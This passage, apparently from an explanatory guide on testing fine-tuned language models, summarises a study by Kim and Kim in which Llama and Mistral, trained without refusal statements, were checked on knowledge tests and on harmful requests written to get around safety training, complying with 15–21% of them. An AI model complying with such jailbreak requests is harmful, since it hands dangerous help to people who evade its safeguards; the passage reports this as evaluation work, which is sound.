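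Finally, the tester should also run harmful requests and check unrelated abilities. Kim and Kim found no consistent change on six tests of knowledge and reasoning after removing refusal statements. They also tested harmful requests written to get around safety training. Averaged over four collections of these requests, Llama complied with 20% after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on statements and rationales. The figures for Mistral were 15% and 16%, so removing the statements did not measurably increase either model's compliance with these harder requests.
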